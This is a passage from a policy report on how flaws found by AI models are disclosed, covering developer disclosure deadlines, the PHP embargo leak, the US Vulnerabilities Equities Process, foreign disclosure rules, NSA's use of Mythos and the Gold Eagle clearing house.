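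The largest cloud companies had spent months preparing, but smaller ones such as Scaleway and Packet found out when the public did and shared what they knew to catch up. The developers of FreeBSD, another free operating system, heard only in late December. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, later complained that Intel had kept the distributors it told from talking to one another, so they duplicated work.

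Intel told members of Congress that it had informed only companies that could help protect users and had seen no sign of attacks. Alibaba fits that description, since it runs one of the world's largest clouds. But smaller cloud providers also had customers to protect, and they got no warning. A maker that decides alone will tend to think first of its biggest customers, because it already works with them and each can secure many machines at once. Anthropic's choice of partners similarly mixes good reasons with commercial convenience.

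### Anthropic's deadlines: 90 days now, 30 or 45 from January

Anthropic decides for itself how long makers get to fix the flaws that its models find. The current version of its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* gives them 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest, but only for flaws reported on or after 1 January 2027. Flaws reported earlier keep the previous policy's 90-day deadline.

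| | Reports before 1 January 2027 | Reports from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical and high-severity flaws | 90 days | 30 days |
| All other flaws | 90 days | 45 days |
| Flaws under active attack | 7 days | 7 days |
| Wait before Anthropic turns to an outside coordinator if the maintainer doesn't respond | 30 days | 15 days |
| Wait between a patch and full technical details | 45 days | 30 days |

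Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (16 November 2026) explains the change by saying that models now help to write fixes and that Anthropic sees more rediscovery as models improve. It gives no figure for the increase.

Under the new deadlines, a maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days. Anthropic will agree on a separate timetable for software that is hard to update, such as systems in critical infrastructure, and for flaws that require a change to a technical standard. It also generally accepts the maintainer's rating of a flaw's severity, so rating a flaw as medium instead of high gives the maintainer 15 more days. The shorter deadlines don't cover findings that no person has reviewed.

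Anthropic has not always enforced the existing limit. In November, some of its reports of high- and critical-severity flaws were more than 90 days old and still unpublished, and it gave the maintainers another 30 days. It may have had good reason to wait, since publishing would have exposed everyone who ran the software. But a deadline hurries makers only if they expect the finder to enforce it, and Project Zero's record gives them much more reason to expect that than Anthropic's does.

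### OpenAI's five-stage plan and the PHP flaws

OpenAI addressed a different part of the problem in October 2026, namely how to widen the circle when thousands of organisations need to prepare for the same flaw. Its plan has five stages, which Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, set out:

1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw, judge its impact, and build and test a fix. They also use frontier models to look for ways around the patch and for related flaws.
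2. Organisations that need a head start get one. A distributor might adapt the fix to an older release, a hosting provider might test a workaround, and a security company might write firewall rules that block the attack.
3. The responders bring in governments.
4. Once the fix and the date are settled, maintainers tell more distributors, service providers and operators.
5. After the patch is out, the responders publish guidance and help operators install it.

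Maintainers make the final decision on early disclosure. Who hears early depends on whether an organisation protects others, how long it needs to act, and whether it can keep sensitive information safe. Comparable organisations should get the same treatment. Each should receive only what its job requires, which might be signs of an attack to look for in network logs or, at most, a working exploit.

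These criteria would have helped the small cloud companies in 2018, since those companies protect customers just as the large ones do. The third stage would also have spared the US government from learning about Meltdown in the news. But the demand for secure handling still favours large firms with their own security teams, and the maintainers' final say may be weaker in practice. In *Patch the Planet*, OpenAI says it led the coalition that dealt with the PHP flaws, while PHP's maintainers led the fixes and the release. A small team that depends on OpenAI for models, testing and contacts could find it hard to overrule OpenAI on who should be told.

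The plan came out of two months of work on PHP. The security company Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol to find one of the two flaws, and another company, Wiz, independently found both. Wiz and the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare were among the partners that helped prepare protections in advance. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, judged the process a model of cooperation that broke down at the last moment.

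The first known attempt to exploit the flaws came on 17 October, four days before the patches, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026). *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) reports that details then leaked a day before the scheduled release. The PHP Foundation also accused Chainguard, which sells hardened versions of open-source software, of breaking the embargo, according to *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches* (Gooding, 2026).

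Chainguard shipped fixes early, and its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, justified this by citing reports that attackers were already exploiting the flaws. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, found those reports unconvincing and called the early release the wrong decision. Even good evidence of attacks would support releasing the patch to everyone more strongly than it would support one company shipping it alone. An early fix protects that company's customers, but it can show attackers where to look while everyone else is still waiting for the patch.

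Mass attacks began soon after the patches came out on 21 October. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline as a precaution. According to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026), operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the update and how to tell that it had worked. By the end of the month, Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, thought that a wave of mass website hacks had largely been averted. But some attackers compromised 24 firewalls and breached a network linked to the US government, according to Corvin (2026) in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*.

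The embargo probably did more good than harm, since it gave the maintainers about two months in which nobody is known to have attacked. From January, Anthropic will normally allow half that time for a critical flaw. OpenAI has not settled on a length, and has asked maintainers, researchers and operators how long embargoes should last and how to weigh early notice against the risk of leaks.

### 5,087 reports and 629 patches

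PHP had the attention of several large companies. Most projects that receive reports from AI developers have far less help. By 2 November 2026 Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of them, or about 12%. Anthropic publishes the counts on a dashboard:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates produced by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
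| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after outside review | 1,862 |
| Reported directly by Anthropic, without that review | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

Maintainers haven't necessarily failed to fix the other 88%. The 12% leaves out fixes they didn't tell Anthropic about, and many reports are too recent for anyone to have finished a patch. The 3,225 direct reports may include false alarms, which need no fix, and some real flaws are in code that attackers can't normally reach, so maintainers may reasonably leave them alone. On the other hand, a patch counts as soon as the maintainer releases it, even if hardly anyone has installed it.

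A rough calculation suggests that normal delays alone don't explain the gap. It assumes that Anthropic sent its reports at a steady rate from 7 April, when it launched Project Glasswing, and that open-source maintainers worked as fast as the makers in the Zero Day Initiative sample, whose median fix took 96 to 119 days. Around half of the reports would then be older than the median repair time, and at least half of those would have been patched, so at least 22% of all reports would have a known patch. The real figure is lower, which could mean that Anthropic sent most of its reports late in the period, that many fixes went unrecorded, or that volunteers are slower than companies. The totals can't distinguish between these explanations, but the share of reports older than 90 days that have a patch would be much more informative.

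Maintainers have responded to 71% of the reports, so most of the backlog consists of flaws they have read about but not yet released a fix for. If they don't release fixes faster, many flaws will become public under the 30-day and 45-day deadlines before a patch exists.

There is also a backlog of findings that haven't been sent to the makers. The outside firms had confirmed 4,147 more findings than Anthropic had passed on from their reviews. Some duplicate flaws that others had already reported, but Anthropic acknowledges that many are real and remain unreported because it and its partners lack the capacity to report them. Anthropic and the security firms know about these flaws but the makers don't, so the makers can't fix them or decide whom to tell.

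### Makers who hide flaws, favour customers or lack staff

A maker that controls what the public learns about flaws in its software has a reason to play them down. In 2005 the network equipment company Cisco went to court to stop the researcher Michael Lynn from speaking again about how to take over its routers. More often than suing, makers fix flaws quietly. Some maintainers who received Anthropic's reports shipped a fix without publishing an advisory, a choice Anthropic leaves to them. Users may put off installing what looks like an ordinary update, even though attackers can work out the flaw by examining the changed code.

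Deadlines limit how long a maker can keep a flaw quiet, and finders can publish some information before the deadline. Project Zero names the maker, the product and the date soon after each report, without describing the flaw. Anthropic's public ledger shows the assessed severity of each reported finding but keeps the project's name hidden until the disclosure period ends. Customers can learn more from Project Zero's method about whether their supplier has a reported flaw it hasn't disclosed, but the method also gives attackers a hint about where to search.

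Favouritism is harder to prevent, because finders and security companies, as well as makers, can practise it. Searchlight Cyber, a security company, found a flaw in the website software WordPress and told its paying customers more than two days before the advisory and patch appeared. Attackers were exploiting the flaw less than two days after the patch. The company presented the head start as a benefit of being its customer. It surely helped those customers, but everyone else who ran WordPress learned of the flaw no earlier than the attackers did.

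Athena, a coalition of two dozen companies led by Chainguard, uses a method that creates a similar advantage. According to SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026), it removes duplicate reports, sends the rest to maintainers in batches and rebuilds affected projects as hardened versions before public disclosure. Users of the hardened versions are protected while the flaw is still secret. Maintainers could demand that all Athena members follow the linux-distros rule against private use, but a volunteer who needs Athena's patches has little power to insist.

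Staff shortages may be the most serious weakness in leaving everything to makers. Microsoft's November 2026 security update dealt with 1,252 vulnerabilities, according to Washington Spectator's *Patch work* (2026), but small teams with few resources maintain much of the software the internet runs on. Someone who maintains a software library in the evenings can't fix vulnerabilities at Microsoft's pace, even if the finder's reports are well written.

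Supporters reply that finders and large users should supply the missing labour and leave the decisions to the maintainers. Anthropic includes a candidate patch with its reports where it can and offers to help finish it. Maintainers of critical projects can apply for OSS Scanner, a free service that periodically checks their code with Anthropic's strongest models. Eligible maintainers and contributors can also get six months of Claude free. By late June, Athena had handled over 20,000 findings and written more than 2,000 patches for 500 projects. Akrites, launched by the Linux Foundation, adds a shared response team. Its *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together* lists Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI among Akrites' backers. The PHP Foundation has asked the companies that run on PHP to pay for its security work.

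Suggested patches save the most time when the repair is simple. They would have helped less with PHP in 2024, when the team had several possible fixes and couldn't agree on which would do the least damage. Money for more core developers might have helped more, since someone has to understand the code well enough to choose between fixes.

Anthropic also tries to agree on a sustainable pace before it sends a large number of findings to one project. Without this, overwhelmed maintainers would fix fewer flaws. But the deadline starts only when Anthropic sends the report. While a finding is in the queue, it has no deadline, the software's maker doesn't know about it, and the AI developer continues to hold it.

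## The case for government review: keep a flaw or disclose it

AI developers and software makers usually want a flaw repaired and disagree mainly about timing and who should know. But a government may want the flaw left open. An agency that discovers a way into a popular phone can protect every owner by telling the manufacturer, or it can keep quiet and use the flaw to read a terrorist suspect's messages.

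Supporters of government review argue that the state should decide whether to keep a flaw secret or disclose it. The state has lawful intelligence, police and military uses for some flaws, and it also has to protect the public from attacks that use the same flaws. Legislators and courts can hold it to account for how it balances these interests, which they can't easily do with an AI company. But the agencies that judge whether secrecy is worth the risk include those that gain most from secrecy.

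### Why governments want unpatched flaws

Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator in 2017, defended keeping some flaws for use against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked". He called weighing the risks and benefits a vital responsibility of the federal government, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017).

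Police need flaws for more ordinary investigations. When encryption stops them from reading a suspect's messages in transit, they can break into the phone that stores them. Governments employ researchers to look for suitable flaws and sometimes buy them on the open market, as Schwartz (2019) describes in *The Future of Vulnerabilities Equities Processes Around the World*. The National Security Agency (NSA), which carries out much of the US government's hacking, set aside $25.1 million for such purchases in 2013, according to a leaked budget. By 2024, one broker was offering up to $7 million for a single method of breaking into an iPhone.

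Some supporters also doubt that disclosure does much to protect ordinary people. The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, published the argument that a grandmother with an old computer is already exposed to publicly known flaws that have gone unfixed on it, some for up to a decade, so automatic patching would help her but one more disclosure would not. This argument works well for neglected routers but poorly for phones and browsers, which mostly update themselves and which police and spies most want to get into.

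Agencies do disclose flaws that would be useful for spying. In January 2020 the NSA announced that it had found a critical flaw in a Windows 10 cryptographic library and reported it to Microsoft. An attacker could have used the flaw to read encrypted web traffic or pass off malware as Microsoft's own code, according to *A role for the vulnerabilities equities process in securing software supply chains* (Loomis and Scott, 2021).

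### The US process, step by step

The United States decides whether to keep or disclose a flaw through its Vulnerabilities Equities Process. An "equity" is an agency's stake in that decision. *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), usually called the charter, sets out the rules. It covers newly discovered flaws that are not publicly known, and favours disclosure unless an agency can demonstrate an overriding interest in using the flaw.

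Ten departments and agencies sit on the Equities Review Board: the Departments of State, the Treasury, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce, the Office of Management and Budget, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and the CIA. NSA and the military's Cyber Command take part through the Department of Defense, and the FBI through Justice. A White House official directs the process. NSA also serves as the board's secretariat, receiving and circulating submissions and keeping the records.

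Suppose an NSA analyst uses a frontier model to examine a remote-access gateway, a device that lets staff log in to their employer's network from home. The model finds a way to log in without a password. Hospitals, banks and several foreign ministries use the device. NSA wants to keep the flaw secret, but two other departments disagree. The table gives the timeline of the case in business days.

| Step | Time limit | The gateway flaw |
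|---|---|---|
| The agency submits the flaw and recommends disclosing or restricting it | As soon as practicable | Day 0: NSA recommends keeping it |
| The secretariat notifies the other agencies | 1 business day | Day 1 |
| Agencies with a stake agree or object | 5 business days | Day 6: Homeland Security and the Treasury object |
| The agencies discuss their differences | 7 business days | Day 13: they still disagree |
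| The board decides, by majority vote if it has to | Monthly meeting, or sooner if urgent | Day 34 at the latest |
| The government tells the maker, if the board chose disclosure | 7 business days where possible | Day 41 |

The maker can start on a patch only after 41 business days, or just over eight weeks. If the losing agency contests the decision, it goes to the National Security Council, which takes longer. If NSA had recommended disclosure and nobody had objected, the maker could have known in under three weeks. For comparison, three separate parties reported the same PHP flaw within six weeks of one another.

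The charter sorts the arguments into four groups:

- **Defence:** how many people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether the maker can fix it and users will install the fix.
- **Intelligence, police and military use:** what the flaw would give access to, how important those targets are, whether there is another way to reach them, and whether disclosure would reveal an agency's methods.
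- **Commercial relations:** what it would do to the government's dealings with industry if companies learned that it had known.
- **International relations:** what other countries would do if they learned the same thing.

For the gateway, the first group strongly favours disclosure. Hospitals depend on the device, and if NSA's model found the flaw in an afternoon, somebody else's model probably can too. The second group might still outweigh the first if one of those foreign ministries were a priority target that NSA could not reach by any other route. The charter assigns no weights to the groups. Michael Daniel, who chaired the process under President Obama, said it had "no hard and fast rules", as FCW reported in *Ex-White House officials call for reform of zero-day disclosures* (2016). A differently composed board could therefore reach the opposite decision on the same facts.

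The board also has options between full disclosure and silence. It can tell some organisations how to protect themselves without describing the flaw, limit how agencies use it, warn allies in secret or inform the maker indirectly. It might give hospitals a safer configuration for the gateway while NSA continued to use the flaw abroad, although anyone who studied the new configuration could guess where to look for it. If the board keeps a flaw, it has to reconsider the decision every year until the flaw is public or fixed.

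### Exceptions and reporting

An agency that buys a flaw may have signed a contract that forbids disclosing it. Under the charter, non-disclosure agreements and similar promises to companies or foreign governments can limit what the board can decide. These limits matter for police tools. In 2016 the FBI paid an outside party to unlock the iPhone of one of the San Bernardino shooters and then did not submit the method for review. FCW reported critics' view that agencies could manipulate such an opaque process.

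Ari Schwartz and Rob Knake, two former White House officials, proposed that year in a paper for Harvard's Belfer Center that agencies be banned from signing such agreements with researchers and resellers, and that the secretariat move from NSA to the Department of Homeland Security. The 2017 charter made the criteria public, as they had also asked, but kept the exception for agreements and left the secretariat at NSA.

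Another exception covers flaws that security researchers report to the government so that the maker can fix them quickly. The agencies do not debate whether to keep these flaws secret. Without this rule, researchers would have good reason not to report flaws to the government.

The charter requires an annual report with at least an unclassified summary, and it allows the administration to share the report with Congress. A law passed in December 2019 made that sharing compulsory. The intelligence committees now receive the number of flaws that agencies submitted, the number they disclosed and the number that fell under the exceptions, so legislators can ask about the flaws that agencies kept. The public gets only totals for disclosed and patched flaws and cannot tell whether the share that agencies keep is changing.

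### 39 disclosures in a year

The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review, counting only those in products made or used in the United States. The rest included flaws that makers had fixed before the NSA told them. A high percentage is only partly reassuring, because an agency could disclose nine minor flaws and keep one that gives access to every phone.

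The first unclassified total is for 2023, when the government disclosed 39 flaws to makers or the public, including ten it had kept in an earlier year. The published figures do not include how many it kept. Jason Healey, another former White House official, estimated in 2016 that the government held dozens of zero-days in all and added only a few each year.

Those numbers are small compared with the number of flaws AI models find. Anthropic alone had reported 5,087 flaws in open-source projects by early November 2026, about 130 times the government's total for 2023. *What Is Claude Mythos and Why Is Anthropic Restricting Access?* (Urwin, 2026) reports that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had helped find in a single release of Firefox. In April the same model found 90 critical flaws and 141 important ones in Microsoft's SharePoint, according to a ProPublica article that Techdirt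 republished.

Anthropic has reported an average of about 740 flaws a month since the launch of Project Glasswing. If an agency used similar models and submitted findings at that rate, the secretariat would have to circulate about 35 flaws every working day, and ten departments and agencies would have five days to decide whether they had a stake in each one. Most flaws would never reach the board, because nobody would object to disclosure. But even if agencies disputed only 5%, the board would have 37 hard cases at each monthly meeting, nearly as many as the flaws the government disclosed in all of 2023.

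The comparison exaggerates the burden in one respect, because Anthropic's total includes unreviewed reports and some flaws too minor to interest spy agencies. But AI does not mainly find trivial flaws. Google found that AI-discovered vulnerabilities were more likely than others to let an attacker run code remotely (Kovacs, *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery*, 2026). Agencies most want to keep such flaws, which are also the ones the public most needs fixed.

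### Healey and Daniel's call to move beyond the process

Healey and Daniel (2026), in *After the Flood*, argue that the coming flood of AI-discovered flaws requires the government to change how it decides which ones to retain for offensive operations. They trace the current process to a period when NSA's own hackers considered some flaws so dangerous that they wanted the makers to know about them, and the government needed a way to decide which flaws to disclose. Daniel's view carries particular weight because he once ran the process and defended its reliance on case-by-case judgement.

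Case-by-case judgement suits a government that finds a few flaws at great expense. Each flaw justifies a meeting, and a wrong decision affects one product. When a model finds dozens in a day, the meetings delay disclosure, and a flaw awaiting review is as dangerous to the public as one the board has voted to keep secret.

Earlier reformers mostly wanted to make the process more accountable, not faster. Third Way's *To Patch or Not to Patch* proposed seven steps the Biden administration could take to make it more transparent and accountable. Willcockson's *Revamping the Vulnerabilities Equities Process* called for a statute that would make coordinated disclosure the default. A statute would be harder for a new administration to drop than the charter, which is only executive policy. In 2017, Congress considered writing the process into law but did not.

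A law making disclosure the default could also help the board handle the volume of flaws. The government would report every flaw to the product's maker after a few days unless a named official applied to keep it secret, and the board would review only those applications. Officials would have to justify secrecy rather than wait for someone to justify disclosure. Agencies could defeat the reform by applying to keep every flaw secret, so the law would need to limit applications. Setting that limit would be a political decision about how much hacking the government should do.

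### Whether AI will use up the flaws that governments rely on

The cryptographer Matthew Green expects government hackers to face something closer to a shortage of flaws than a glut. If technology companies search their own code continuously and patch what they find, fewer flaws will remain for agencies to use or for brokers to sell. Police would then find it harder to get around encryption, even though the encryption itself would be no stronger. Ofonagoro (2026) points out in *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* that agencies would be competing with the AI systems that companies use to eliminate flaws.

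Others expect the supply of flaws to last. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, thinks that AI will keep uncovering critical flaws for years. He said in October that his company already knew of several more severe ones in other critical software (TechSpot, *AI will keep uncovering critical software flaws for years, says Cloudflare CEO*, 2026). In *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, Healey (2026) compares the near future with January 2003, when the SQL Slammer worm spread through one widespread flaw and the investment bank where he worked cut itself off from the internet for a week.

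Both views could be right about different products. Companies such as Google and Apple can scan their code every day and update millions of phones automatically, so the supply of exploitable flaws in those phones may well shrink. That would hurt police more than the military, because police mostly need to get into suspects' phones. But an industrial controller whose maker has gone out of business will keep its flaws no matter how many models find them.

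Scarcity would make an agency with only one way into a new phone fight harder to keep it. But when many models are searching the same code, a flaw in it is also more likely to reach a criminal or a foreign service, or to be patched. A flaw worth keeping now may not be worth keeping two months later, so a yearly reassessment is too slow. Government exploits have also leaked before, and once an exploit is stolen, others can use it in their own attacks.

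### Britain, China and the European Union

Other governments have made different choices about who learns of a flaw and when.

| | Who learns | When | Is offensive use barred? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US equities process | Agencies with a stake, then the maker if the board discloses | Agencies: 1 business day after submission. Maker: within 7 business days of the decision where possible | No, deciding on it is one purpose of the process |
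| UK equities process | GCHQ and its advisers, then the maker if they release it | No public time limit for the first decision | No, for the same reason |
| China's 2021 rules | The industry ministry, which shares reports with the police ministry and internet regulator | Within 48 hours of the maker learning of the flaw | Not for the state |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | The national response team and ENISA, then teams in other affected countries | 24 hours for a warning and 72 hours for details, once the maker knows of an attack | No express ban |

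In 2018, GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, published its process for deciding whether to disclose a flaw. It starts from the position that disclosure is in the national interest. Technical experts consider each flaw, and a more senior board takes the difficult ones. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre, the defensive part of GCHQ, chairs the committee that oversees the process. GCHQ reviews each decision to keep a flaw at least once a year, and the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, an independent judge, also oversees the process. The US system has no such judge. But in Britain fewer departments argue over each flaw, and the government does not publish how many it keeps.

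China's rules, which took effect in September 2021, require the maker of a network product, which covers most software and hardware, to report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it, usually long before a fix exists. Researchers may not give unpublished details to anyone abroad except the maker. When an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business reported the severe Log4Shell flaw to the software's American maintainers that year, the ministry suspended a partnership with the company for not telling it promptly. In 2023 Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced how reports pass from the ministry to organisations that work with China's foreign intelligence service. The rules do not prevent spies from using the reports, though this research does not prove that they do.

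This affects flaws found by American models too. If Anthropic reports a flaw to a company that sells its product in China, the company may have to tell the Chinese ministry within two days. Under Anthropic's deadlines from January, the public could wait another 28 days to hear about a critical flaw. Choosing partners carefully doesn't prevent the leak, because the company's legal duty applies once it receives the report.

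The EU rule applies much less often. Since 11 September 2026, makers of digital products sold in the EU have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. They do not have to report a flaw that a model has found but nobody has yet used, so the rule would not cover most of Anthropic's reports. Makers must also warn affected users, which gives outsiders information that the Chinese rule does not. Google's *Escaping the Doom Loop* had already committed the company to go further by disclosing publicly whenever it had evidence of attacks on its products.

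Security experts objected to the EU plan in 2023. They feared that governments would build up a list of working, unpatched attacks, and they asked the EU to forbid using it for surveillance or offence. The final law lets a national team delay sharing a report for security reasons, but it does not ban those uses. The risk is smaller than under the Chinese rule because at least one attacker already has the flaw, but a government could still use it against everyone who hasn't installed the patch.

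### What NSA did with Mythos

The dilemma became more pressing when NSA obtained Mythos Preview. Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) cited two sources who said in April that the agency was using the model, even though the Department of Defense, which oversees NSA, was arguing in court that Anthropic was a risk to its supply chain. One source said NSA was among the organisations Anthropic had not named. British agencies said they had access to the model through AISI.

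Officials later told Bloomberg that NSA had tested Mythos on Microsoft software and liked its speed, according to eWeek's *NSA Tests Anthropic's Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws*. They did not say which flaws it found or whether NSA already knew of them. In June an official told the Associated Press that Mythos had identified flaws in highly secure government systems within hours during a joint test with intelligence agencies. Senator Mark Warner had earlier made a stronger claim at a hearing, citing the head of NSA, that Mythos broke into almost all of the classified systems in hours. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says* reports that the official distinguished finding flaws from exploiting them. NSA declined to comment.

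The evidence for offensive use is thinner. The Financial Times reported in June that NSA had begun exploring Mythos for offensive operations with help from Anthropic's engineers. According to Curry (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*, the engineers were teaching officials to use the model and building custom applications, but it was unclear whether NSA had used it in live operations. Ferreira (2026), in *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, puts the number of engineers inside the agency at about half a dozen. Both articles rely on the Financial Times report, so they don't confirm each other.

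NSA lost its access in June when Anthropic disabled its models to comply with the export control directive, according to IANS Research's *Mythos Finds Security Flaws on Govt Systems, Experts Warn Against Hype* (2026). Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, which may or may not have included NSA.

Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that CISA, the government's main civilian cyber defender, had been briefed by Anthropic but did not have Mythos in April, while other agencies were using it. CISA belongs to the Department of Homeland Security, one of the review board members most likely to argue for disclosure. Without the model, CISA could not check for itself how easily an attacker with similar tools would find a flaw that NSA wanted to keep.

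### Which AI-discovered flaws the US process covers

The charter predates these models, but it applies when the government learns of a new flaw, regardless of what tool found it. If NSA staff find a flaw in Microsoft's software with Mythos, they should submit it like any other. Officials should do the same with a flaw they discover while vetting a new model under Executive Order 14409 before its release.

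A flaw that Anthropic finds and reports only to the maker is outside the review process because the government never learns of it. If Anthropic also tells CISA so that the maker can fix the flaw, the exception for rapid disclosure should keep the agencies from debating whether to exploit it. The exception should also cover reports sent for repair to Gold Eagle, the government's new clearing house. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts consider Gold Eagle's promises overblown. Developers would be wise to get written confirmation that the exception applies, since it depends on an intention to disclose quickly and a delayed report could lose its protection.

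Private agreements create the largest gap. A developer could share a flaw with NSA on condition that the agency tells nobody else, and the charter would let that promise restrict the board. Until May, Glasswing's confidentiality terms kept partners' findings within the programme. Whether NSA's agreement contained similar terms is not public. If it did, a contract between a company and one agency could have limited a decision that the charter gives to ten departments and agencies.

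## The case for a government clearing house with first access to models

A government can also collect vulnerabilities to get them fixed. The United States opened a clearing house for this purpose, Gold Eagle, in July 2026. The executive order behind it also invites AI developers to give the government their most capable models before giving them to their partners.

The first argument for a clearing house is that it would reduce duplicated work. If ten companies point similar models at the same popular library, each pays to find much the same flaws. The maintainers then get ten overlapping sets of reports that nobody has ranked against each other, while less well-known software goes unexamined. A body that knows who is scanning what can direct some of the companies to other software, merge duplicate reports and put the most dangerous flaws first. At the launch, Cybersecurity Dive reported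 that the government wanted to spread the country's vulnerability hunters and their AI tools across the widest possible range of software.

Industry groups such as Athena and Akrites already do some of this, but a government has advantages they lack. Its intelligence agencies know which systems foreign hackers are trying to enter, which helps it rank vulnerabilities. Companies that share threat information with it, or with each other, are protected from lawsuits and antitrust claims under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026). This protection matters when the companies are rival banks or rival AI developers.

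A government can also help organisations that no developer would choose as partners. Bob Costello, a former chief information officer of CISA, argued in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense* that shared information would help local governments and other small operators that can't find or handle new flaws alone. The response to attacks that exploited the logging tool Log4j in 2021 is a precedent for public coordination on this scale. Few companies had documented which of their products contained open-source code of this kind. CISA and private companies needed months to find and fix the affected software, according to CyberScoop's *White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*.

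### What Executive Order 14409 provides

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Section 2 covers the clearing house, and section 3 covers access to models.

| Clause | What it provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 2(c)(iii) | CISA helps agencies, states and operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get security tools, including frontier models "where appropriate" | Who pays |
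| 2(d) | Treasury forms a clearing house with voluntary help from industry. It coordinates scanning, finds and confirms flaws, and coordinates repairs and the distribution of patches | Whether agencies may keep a flaw or use it |
| 3(a) | NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability | Where the threshold lies |
| 3(b)(ii) | Developers can give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners" | What agencies may do with flaws they find in that time |
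| 3(b)(iii) | Developers can work with the government to choose the partners who get early access | Who decides if they disagree |
| 3(c) | Nothing in section 3 authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models | What the government may do under other laws |

Section 3(b) required a framework by 1 August to fill in some of these details. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the administration finished it on time, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that the administration then decided to show it only to participating companies, which leaves US allies and outside researchers guessing how the policy works. The government has classified the tests and the threshold but not the framework itself. According to The Next Web, an official told reporters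 that the framework being unclassified was no reason to broadcast it to everyone.

Sources who attended briefings told Axios that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and that it doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art". The government therefore gets early access only to models whose developers can already limit who uses them. An open model like GLM 5.3, which nearly matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits, falls outside the framework.

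### Thirty days for the government, then the partners

The order gives the government 30 days with a model before selected partners get it, and sets no length for the partners' own head start. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware. Some accounts instead describe the 30 days as a wait before public release. Breaking Defense (2026), for example, reported that the government and the partners would both have early access during that time.

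This sequence could delay defenders. By the estimates that Landolt and colleagues used in their game, a defender with Mythos Preview takes about 10.2 weeks to find a flaw and ship a patch. GLM 5.3 arrived about 17 weeks after partners first had Mythos Preview. If partners start on the first day, the average patch has 6.8 weeks to spread before GLM 5.3 appears. Assuming that 11% of the remaining unpatched machines install the patch each week, about 55% of machines have it by then. If partners start 30 days later, the patch has only 2.5 weeks to spread and reaches about 25%.

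Those figures apply only if no repairs begin during the government's 30 days. If agencies spend the month searching widely used software and reporting the flaws they find to its makers, the makers lose no repair time and may start sooner than under the developer's own programme. The benefit of giving the government first access therefore depends on whether agencies promptly report what they find.

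Government could correct some of the faults of private selection by helping to choose partners. A developer tends to know large technology companies and its own customers, whereas officials responsible for water or hospitals may know which small supplier half the country's clinics depend on. Under clause 3(b)(iii), early access is meant to promote secure innovation and strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, which would justify including such a supplier.

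But the clause sets no criteria for choosing between applicants and gives those who are refused no way to appeal. In *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale interprets it as allowing access for "government-selected" partners, which goes further than the order's language of collaboration. Because the framework is secret, a company that doesn't get access can't tell whether the developer or the government kept it out. Nolan (2026) reported critics' warning that Washington may be quietly deciding who gets a head start in the AI race. That worry is plausible because the administration was already fighting one leading developer, Anthropic, in court.

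### How Gold Eagle handles a report

The White House launched Gold Eagle on 14 July. Treasury manages it, with CISA, the rest of the Department of Homeland Security and the Department of Defense contributing. Officials' statements suggest that a report passes through four steps:

1. A finder submits the flaw through the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), a platform run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Anyone can send a report.
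2. Software checks reports in bulk, removes duplicates and ranks what remains.
3. The institute's CERT Coordination Center, which has handled disclosures for decades, receives the ranked reports and can contact the software's maker.
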